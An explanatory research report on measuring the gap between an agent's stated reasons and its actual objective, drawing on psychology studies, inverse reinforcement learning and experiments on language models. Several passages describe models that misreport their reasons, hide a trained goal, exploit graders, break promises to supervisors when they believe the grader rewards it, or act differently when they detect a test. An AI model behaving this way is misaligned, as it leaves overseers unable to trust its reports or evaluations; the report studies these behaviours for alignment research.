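# Measuring the gap between an agent's stated reasons and its actual objective

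## The stated reason, the operative objective and the score between them

A truthfulness index is a score for how well an agent's account of its own reasons agrees with what drives its choices. This report uses the term for a family of scores that psychologists and AI researchers have built under various names, since no standard measure is called a truthfulness index. The agent may be a person, a company or an AI system. Most of the recent work concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own and now also act for people by buying things, writing software and answering customers.

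Asking an agent for its reasons is easy, and someone who trusts the answer will use it to predict what the agent does next or to decide whether to leave it in charge. If the answer is wrong, that person may be worse off than if they had never asked.

### What agents say about themselves

A stated reason is anything an agent says about why it made a choice or what it is trying to achieve. Language models produce three main kinds: the reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer or action; the explanation it gives afterwards when asked why; and the general description of its goals, which need not concern any particular decision.

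All three can go wrong, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examined the internal computations of the company's Claude models, has an example of each. Given a hint about the answer to a hard maths problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards, writing a trace with intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. When researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, but internally one path of computation had estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined the last digit. A version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal was reluctant to reveal that goal when asked directly.

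A trace comes before the act and can influence it, so asking for reasons may alter the decision under study. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, raise this as a general objection to models' explanations of themselves, and cite evidence that asking for an explanation changes how accurately a model answers. An explanation given after the act cannot change the choice, but the model can construct it from the question and the answer alone. A general description of goals has to be checked against a pattern of choices rather than a single one.

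### The operative objective, and a worked example

The operative objective is the weighting of outcomes that best explains the agent's choices, including how they change when circumstances change. Those changes matter because a buyer who always picks the same supplier may care about its low price or about who owns it, and only a change in price or ownership would show which. The definition applies whether or not the agent wants anything in the human sense.

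Researchers usually write the objective as attribute weights, numbers that measure how much each feature of an option counts in a choice. In an invented example, a firm lets an AI agent choose its suppliers. The middle column below shows the weights that best account for the agent's choices, and the right column shows the weights the agent gives when the firm asks for its reasons.

| Attribute | Operative weight | Stated weight |
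|---|---|---|
| Low price | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Quality | 0 | 0.6 |
| The agent's own commission | 0.6 | 0 |

The distance between the two lists is commonly measured with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the entries above average in one list are also above average in the other. Both lists average one third. Subtracting that leaves 0.067, −0.333 and 0.267 for the operative weights, and 0.067, 0.267 and −0.333 for the stated ones. The products of the matching entries add up to −0.173, and the squares of the entries in either list add up to 0.187. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a correlation of about −0.93, which is close to perfect disagreement.

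Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between the two, instead of subtracting one list from the other. Only price has a weight in both lists, so the products add up to 0.16. The squares in each list add up to 0.52, and the ratio is about 0.31. By this score the agent's account looks partly right, but the score could not have been negative because none of the weights is.

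Both numbers are correct, but they respond to different things. If the researcher adds a fourth attribute with zero weight in both lists, such as the colour of the invoice, the correlation rises from −0.93 to −0.33. With seven such attributes it is +0.14, while the cosine stays the same. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how many irrelevant attributes are on the list, which matters when comparing scores across studies.

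Other scores don't use weights. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the rule that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision. The purchasing agent's explanation follows this rule for price but breaks it twice, by leaving out commission and by citing quality. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an observer who has read the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs better than one who has not. Someone who believed the purchasing agent's explanation would correctly expect it to react to a price cut, but would not predict its switch to a supplier that had just doubled the commission.

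### True, honest, faithful, grounded

None of these scores can tell whether the agent was lying. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give definitions that show why. For any statement S:

- a system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true;
- it is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S;
- it is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest system is truthful unless it is deluded, in which case it will state falsehoods in good faith. Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without knowing what the system believes. They also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, the system has an incentive to come to believe the falsehood.

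Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the same distinction in terms of probability. When an agent is asked about a variable Y, the truthful answer is the actual value of Y, while the honest answer is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the two answers coincide if the agent is capable enough and in a position to guess Y correctly.

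Now let Y be the purchasing agent's own weight on commission. The agent may not be able to guess this weight, since a weight can shape every choice without the agent ever observing it. If the agent's best guess is that it cares about quality, then "quality, 0.6" is an honest answer but a false one. The correlation is −0.93, the same as a liar would get, because the index measures accuracy rather than honesty.

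Measuring honesty requires a third quantity, which is what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show how to measure belief, though only about facts in the world and not about the model itself. They ask a model a neutral question several times to establish what it believes, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say otherwise, and count a lie when its statement contradicts the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the levels are out of date, but the finding that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions still applies. Ren and colleagues also object that many tests presented as tests of honesty actually measured accuracy.

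Faithfulness is how accurately a stated reason describes what drove the agent's choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human raters can measure only plausibility, because raters who already understood how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation loses information by simplifying and would fail a strict standard. This is a reason to measure faithfulness with a graded score.

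The last term, grounding, means that the same internal cause produces both a self-report and the behaviour it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tests for this by asking whether the description would change if the internal state were different. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may simply have learned the phrase in training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. If the firm's engineers had trained the purchasing agent to recite its true weights, it would score a perfect 1, but it might keep reciting those weights after an update had changed its choices.

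### How psychologists first measured the gap

Psychologists found this gap in people well before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of small studies comparing what influenced people with what they said had influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer asked about it.

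In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did a word-association task. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson then calculated an "awareness ratio" by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the pairs had influenced. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. This is an early, crude truthfulness index, because nobody knew which students the pairs had influenced. Even with a ratio of 100%, the students who reported an influence could have been different from those who were influenced.

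People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. In one study, 152 students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, some of them in a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted that it would have. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about causes, and are right when the theory happens to fit. They acknowledge choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in general.

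Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the face the participant had rejected and asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%), and at most 26% of swaps were detected in any way, including in interviews afterwards. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Hall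 and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

The Swedish group called this effect choice blindness. It shows that fluency and confidence are weak evidence that a stated reason is true. I would not conclude much more from it, because people who can invent a reason for a choice they did not make may still report correctly on choices they did make.

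Recent evidence suggests that people can often report how much each attribute influenced their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between stated weights and the weights inferred from choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A long list of ignored attributes can distort a correlation, but these figures fell only to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51 when the researchers dropped the attributes to which people had given almost no weight.

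The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Shoppers never suspected that position mattered, whereas Morris and colleagues showed their participants every attribute, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately when influences are salient and plausible. The newer study does count against the older claim on one point, because observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at stating that person's weights than the person was. If people relied only on general theories to report their own weights, the observers should have done about as well.

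### Three steps

Every truthfulness index has to infer the objective, extract the stated reason, and compare the two. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, show these steps clearly in language models. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, each with five randomly drawn attribute weights. To infer the objective, they collected 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for either-or outcomes. To extract the stated reason, they asked the model ten times per character how heavily it was weighing each attribute, and averaged the answers. Then they correlated the two sets of weights. They asked each question in a new conversation so that the model couldn't see its earlier choices and infer its weights from them, as an outside observer could.

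Each step alone can make the score unreliable. The choices may fit several objectives equally well. An agent asked for numbers will give them, whether or not it has anything to base them on. And most stated reasons are sentences, so a judge, often a second language model, must decide whether "we value long-term partnerships" counts as naming the commission.

Even a well-measured gap could come from deception, confusion or messaging, and the purchasing agent would score −0.93 in all three cases. Deception means systematically causing a false belief in others, and some definitions also require intent. In confusion, the agent has no access to what drives its choices and fills in a plausible reason. In messaging, the agent composes a reason to suit an audience or a convention and doesn't offer it as a description of the cause.

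## What choices can reveal about an objective

The purchasing agent's score of −0.93 assumes that we know the agent's operative weights. In practice, a researcher has to infer these weights from the agent's choices, and the same choices often fit several objectives, so a truthfulness index can't be more certain than that inference.

### From choices to a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed choices, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine learns how to earn the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows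 that the two fields arrived at the same formula for how an agent chooses.

The formula needs a value for each action. The value of action a in situation s is the immediate reward plus what the agent can expect afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next situation)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The probability of an action then rises exponentially with its value:

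P(a in s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ (sum of exp(Q(s, b)/σ) over every available action b)

The number σ measures noise. When it is close to zero the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when it is very large the agent chooses almost at random. Some noise is necessary because real agents, unlike a perfect optimiser, don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Without it, a single odd choice would rule out the true reward. Economists attribute the noise to influences that the agent can see and the observer can't.

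To estimate the reward, an analyst repeats four steps:

1. Pick a trial reward function.
2. Work out the value of every action under it.
3. Calculate how probable the observed choices would be.
4. Adjust the reward function to make them more probable.

When no further steps follow a choice, Q equals the reward. If the choice is between two options, the procedure then reduces to the logistic regression that Plunkett and colleagues ran on GPT-4o's choices.

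Suppose the purchasing agent has to choose between two suppliers, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Supplier | Low price | Quality | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Birch | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent's operative weights are 0.4 on price and 0.6 on commission, so Alder is worth 0.74 to it and Birch 0.50. If σ is 0.1, the formula predicts that the agent picks Alder about 92% of the time.

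The reason to estimate an agent's reward, rather than simply copy its past behaviour, is to predict what it will do in conditions that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and used them to calculate the effect of lower taxes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of the app's recommendations by 16–24%.

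### Why the same choices fit different objectives

Each supplier in the table has the same score for quality and commission. The agent's stated weights, 0.4 on price and 0.6 on quality, therefore also give 0.74 and 0.50, and the same 92%. So does any other split of the 0.6 between quality and commission. As long as the two scores match, more choices wouldn't show how the agent splits the 0.6, and the correlation between stated and operative weights could be anywhere from −0.93 to 1.

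This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data do not single out one objective. We can resolve it by offering the agent two suppliers at the same price, one with quality 0.9 and commission 0.3 and the other with the scores reversed. The operative weights predict that the agent takes the higher commission 97% of the time, while the stated weights predict 3%.

Some ambiguities survive every test of this kind. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described one in 1999, under the name of reward shaping. Let Φ be any function that gives a number to each situation. For every move from situation s to situation s′, add this to the reward:

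β × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

After discounting, the amount one step adds for reaching a situation cancels the amount the next step subtracts for leaving it. Over the whole sequence, only −Φ of the starting situation remains, and the agent cannot change that. Every action available in a given situation therefore loses the same amount of value, so the optimal behaviour and the choice probabilities stay the same.

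For the purchasing agent, let Φ be 1 while the firm has a long-term contract with a supplier and 0 otherwise, and let β be 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 to the reward when the agent signs a contract, subtracts 0.1 for each month the contract continues and subtracts 1 when the agent ends it. If the agent ends the contract a month after signing, the discounted penalty is 0.9, which cancels the bonus. If it never ends the contract, the discounted monthly penalties also add up to 0.9. An agent with this shaping therefore behaves exactly like an agent without it.

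Suppose the agent says that it values signing long-term contracts. An index that compared rewards step by step would count the statement as true or false depending on which of the two reward functions the estimator returned. Some distances between reward functions avoid this problem by ignoring shaping. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, because the two functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Mistaking commission for quality, however, leads to wrong predictions when the option with the higher commission is not the better one.

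Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann went further in 2018, proving that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's reward, because behaviour also depends on how the agent pursues that reward. A perfectly rational agent with reward R takes the same action as a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R, since the action R ranks highest is the one −R ranks lowest. In the formula above, changing the sign of both Q and σ leaves every probability unchanged. An agent with no preferences and a fixed habit of making these choices fits equally well. More data cannot separate these explanations, because they predict the same choices in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simple explanations does not help, since the absurd ones are among the simplest.

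On the anti-rational reading, the purchasing agent's weights are −0.4, 0 and −0.6. These correlate with its stated weights at +0.93, so the same agent would count as almost perfectly truthful. Nobody would accept that reading, but rejecting it requires assuming that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants, and the choices alone cannot justify that assumption.

The assumption also fails in more ordinary cases. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the right-most pair of stockings, and a reward function fitted to their choices would give a positive weight to being further right. The analyst has to decide whether position is part of the shoppers' objective or whether they favour the right by mistake while pursuing something else.

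### Recovering objectives from language models

Researchers have tested these methods on language models mostly by training a model on a known reward and then trying to recover it. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired replies from the trained and original models to the same prompts. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the probability that the trained model's reply was the better one followed the exponential rule.

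Their method returns a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single best guess. They fed in the data in five batches, using the distribution from each batch as the starting point for the next, and the distribution narrowed every time. To test whether the narrowing mattered, they retrained the original model on the average estimate. After one batch, the estimate was poor enough for the model to exploit, and its replies avoided toxic words by wandering off topic, repeating themselves or breaking off. With estimates from later batches, the retrained models reduced toxicity about as much as models trained on the true reward. Helpfulness was harder to recover, and the inferred reward ranked only about 73% of pairs correctly.

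A narrow distribution can still be misleading. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty about each weight as independent. But if quality and commission always move together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so a higher weight on one means a lower weight on the other. An approximation that cannot represent this link would tend to produce a distribution that is too narrow and centered on an even split of 0.3 each, which matches neither the agent's operative weights nor its stated ones.

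Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a model before and after training. They give a neural network one reply from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the trained model's reply. If the model's training followed the exponential rule, the score the network learns to give each reply matches the true reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairs. A GPT-4 judge preferred models retrained on the recovered reward to models trained on the true reward in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no detectable difference.

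Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards could have produced the same model, and say they need only one that explains how training changed its behaviour. Their results also show why copying behaviour is weak evidence about the reward. A standard method that learns no separate reward function reproduced the trained model slightly better than theirs did, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%. Both this study and the Alignment Auditor recover the difference that training made and leave out whatever the original model already favoured, whereas an agent that explains itself is usually describing its whole objective.

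*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) looks for objectives that can be stated in words, as agents' reasons are. Besides choices, its system, Obj-Disco, uses the reward model's scores and copies of the language model saved throughout training. It builds a list of objectives one at a time. In each round, a language model reads the replies whose scores the current list explains worst and proposes an objective to help explain them. Other models then check that the new objective has a clear meaning and that the trained model's score on it follows a predictable trend over training. Models trained on the finished lists earned more than 90% of the true reward.

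People found the objectives much harder to recognise. Chen and colleagues showed participants examples that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective, and asked them which of four objectives it was. Participants answered correctly 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were chosen at random and the 25% expected from guessing.

The lists also varied from run to run. In one case study, the reward model was meant to promote helpfulness but also encouraged some bad behaviour. Obj-Disco listed an undesirable objective in 58.8% of 34 runs and none in the rest. In the run that Chen and colleagues present in detail, "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" had a weight of only 0.08. A list can therefore account for most of a reward and still omit the part an auditor would most want to know about.

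How much choices reveal also depends on the kind of objective. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) prompted the model Llama 3.1-8B to play 36 characters exploring a grid. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". Classifiers trained on more than 7,000 episodes identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, but the moral outlook at most 34.0% of the time, where guessing would give 11%.

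Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how directly each trait shows in behaviour. A character that wants wealth keeps collecting it, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, expecting a favour in return or building an alliance. This ambiguity makes stated reasons such as "because it was fair" harder to check.

The 34% may nevertheless understate what behaviour can reveal, because a model does not always adopt the objective its prompt assigns, and no classifier could recover an objective that had no effect on the choices. In one episode, a "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden for abusing inmates, probably because the underlying model's safety training overrode the role.

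### What an experimenter can learn by intervening

All these studies infer an objective from what a model happens to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much that can leave uncertain even when the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one turns out in its current patients. The observer has seen all of this too. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

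Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the AI might be using. Both fit every observation, but the AI would prefer a different treatment for the new patients under each model. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. In other cases the whole range is above or below zero, so the observer can rule out a decision without knowing which model the AI uses.

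Deliberately changing an agent's situation can reveal more about its objective. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this idea to define intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action guaranteed the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

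We can run the same test on the purchasing agent. Suppose the firm guarantees it a commission score of 0.9 whichever supplier it picks. Alder and Birch then differ only in price, so the agent should switch to Birch. If the firm instead guarantees high quality from both suppliers, the agent should stay with Alder. Under the stated weights, it would do the opposite in both cases.

People often act for several reasons at once, so the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would change the decision if all of them were guaranteed. Someone might give to charity to help others, look generous and reduce their tax bill, but keep the money if giving achieved only one of these. They intend all three outcomes, but not the newsletter that the charity sends whether they want it or not.

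This definition refers to the agent's beliefs and utilities, which an observer can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when the experimenter fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree when the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain in utility.

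One agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers placed the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did stop heading for the end.

Applying the definition to language models is harder, because an added sentence can change more than one thing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger.

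Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed a more precise intervention to test whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work in training. The two kinds of model behave alike when the grader rewards what users and developers want. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader rewards something else works badly, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and choose accordingly.

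In one experiment, researchers changed a model's beliefs through further training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then measured how much more often the model used a given style when the grader preferred it in the documents than when the users did.

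Both parties have to appear in the documents because models draw conclusions about one from the other. In early trials where the documents mentioned only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks it failed for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this failure to weak training of that model rather than to the method.

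They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capability, with no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after documents describing a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

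This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty on this task depended on what it believed the grader wanted, but it doesn't show why. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The two motives would lead to different choices only where approval no longer helped with the other goal.

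### Agents that can recognise a test

Any experiment covers a finite number of situations. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that this becomes a serious limit when an agent can detect cues that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes every test in a finite set, and every test contains such a cue, perhaps in its wording or format. A second model could behave exactly like the first when the cue is present and pursue something else when it is absent. Both models would produce the same test results, so any score calculated from those results would be the same for both, even if more tests with the same cue were added.

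The argument would not apply if experimenters could make tests that a model cannot tell from real use. It also doesn't show how many models are like the second one. Santos-Grueiro shows only that such a model is possible by training a small Llama model to comply when a prompt makes the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the prompt merely implies it. There is some evidence that the concern is practical. Højmark and colleagues quote a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and then writes the code that the user would want.

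By this argument, a low score on a truthfulness index is more informative than a high one. If a model's choices contradict its stated reasons during a test, its account is wrong for at least those choices, but if they agree, they may still diverge outside the test.

### Is there an objective to find?

So far the difficulty has been choosing among possible objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective fact about which goals a system has. On a common definition, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour well. They argue that measuring goals this way shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and that several models may fit equally well.

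Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest argument is that the observer has to choose how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. Each description can be made more specific without limit. Looking inside the system may not help, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about language models, since the networks were tiny and a different classifier might have succeeded.

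The natural reply is that attributing a goal to an agent is justified if it helps predict how the agent will behave when circumstances change. Bellot and colleagues note that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather causes food shortages. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate warms, whether or not bears hold such a belief. An experimenter can likewise test whether an agent seeks cheese or yellow things by putting a yellow block in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal measures can be useful, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them.

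For a truthfulness index, it is enough to define an agent's operative objective by the choices it accounts for. The list of attributes is still open to objection, because the researcher writes it. If the list includes "quality" but not "fewer complaints from the warehouse", an agent that cares about complaints may appear to care about quality, and its truthful explanation will lower its score.

### Reporting a range

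Choices usually leave several objectives possible, so an index should cover all of them. A researcher can keep every set of weights that explains the choices about as well as the best one does, calculate the index for each, and report the lowest and highest values. With suppliers like Alder and Birch, the purchasing agent's score ranges from −0.93 to 1, so its choices don't show whether its account is true. If tests that vary quality and commission separately put the weight on commission between 0.5 and 0.6, with 0.4 on price and the rest on quality, the range shrinks to between −0.93 and −0.89, and the account is clearly false.

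A single number would have hidden the difference between these cases. The choices are equally consistent with complete honesty about the weights and with almost complete misreporting, but an even split of 0.3 on quality and 0.3 on commission gives a correlation of 0.19, which would suggest a mildly truthful agent. The range also depends on the assumptions that the agent is competent, that the list contains the attributes that matter, and that the agent behaves the same way outside the tests. A researcher who doubts one of these assumptions should widen the range or say that it holds only if the assumption does. When the range is wide, the most useful next step is to offer the agent choices where the objectives at the two ends of the range favor different options.

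## Experiments in which the objective was planted by training

An experimenter can avoid much of the uncertainty about an agent's objective by choosing the objective and training a model to pursue it. The experimenter then knows what a truthful report should contain. If the firm had trained the purchasing agent to give commission a weight of 0.6 and quality a weight of zero, it could tell that the agent's account was wrong without first looking for suppliers that would reveal whether the agent was choosing on commission or quality.

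The experimenter can also choose the planted objective at random, so that the model can't describe it by guessing what most buyers want, and can ask the same questions of the model from before the training. If that earlier version gives the same correct answers, the trained model's answers are not evidence that it knows its own objective.

Training doesn't always plant what the experimenter intended, so a careful study still checks the model's choices.

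### Random weights

Plunkett and colleagues took all of these precautions with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They drew each fictional character's weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers generated 50 choices per character and trained both models on the resulting 5,000. The examples contained only the options and the choice, so the models never saw a description of the weights that they could later repeat.

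The weights recovered from the models' new choices correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the models had learned most, but not all, of what the experimenters intended, Plunkett and colleagues compared the models' reports with the recovered weights rather than the planted ones. A GPT-4o that recited the planted weights exactly would therefore score only 0.84.

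The models' actual reports scored lower, even after further training:

| Correlation between reported and recovered weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, reports from the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
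| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the trained models' weights, so the correlation of 0.54 must come from something GPT-4o learned from the choices, rather than from guessing at common-sense preferences that the training might have left in place. The correlation is still modest, since the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared), and anyone who relied on a report about a single attribute would often be wrong.

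Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately. They trained them with the planted weights of 50 characters as the correct answers, tested them on the other 50, and repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. After this training, the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation.

The final test used 100 new characters who had not appeared in the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing between two cereals. Here the choices came from the models' existing ideas about what such a person would like. Reports about these preferences also improved, so the models had learned more than a list of planted weights. But these weights were not random, so a model could report them accurately by guessing. Any model could infer Jean Valjean's tastes from the novel, for example. Asking a second model to guess the same weights would show how much of the 0.71 comes from common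 knowledge.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected to produce their answers. Atkinson and colleagues use the same design to study that question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that the model stored a fact about its preferences during training and later retrieved it.

### The same test on people

After training on accurate reports, the models' correlations were about 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. Plunkett and colleagues make this comparison, but the two numbers measure somewhat different things. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across nine attributes and averaged the results, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of all their characters. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could get a near-perfect correlation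 just by naming it. Excluding these people, the average correlations in the two studies of homes were 0.75 and 0.82.

People had also just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, whereas the models had no record of theirs. Observers who saw people's choices reached correlations only 0.17 lower than the choosers themselves for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so much of people's accuracy is available to anyone who watches them choose. The models' 0.54 is therefore more impressive than it looks beside people's 0.80.

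The study of people also covered decision rules other than weighted sums. Only 40% of participants combined all the attributes in a weighted sum. The rest used shortcuts, such as choosing by the most important attribute alone. When Morris and colleagues asked participants which shortcuts they had used, between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. People seem to know which attributes matter to them better than they know how they combine those attributes. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models only on weighted sums, so their results don't show whether a model could report a different rule.

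Decision scientists had expected people to do much worse. Morris and colleagues asked 147 of them to predict the average correlation for homes, and the mean prediction was 0.44.

### Objectives a model does not volunteer

Unlike those models, one that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2025 was trained to hide its aim, which was to exploit flaws in the reward models that act as graders in training. The team compared techniques for exposing this aim. Researchers have since built a replica from the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

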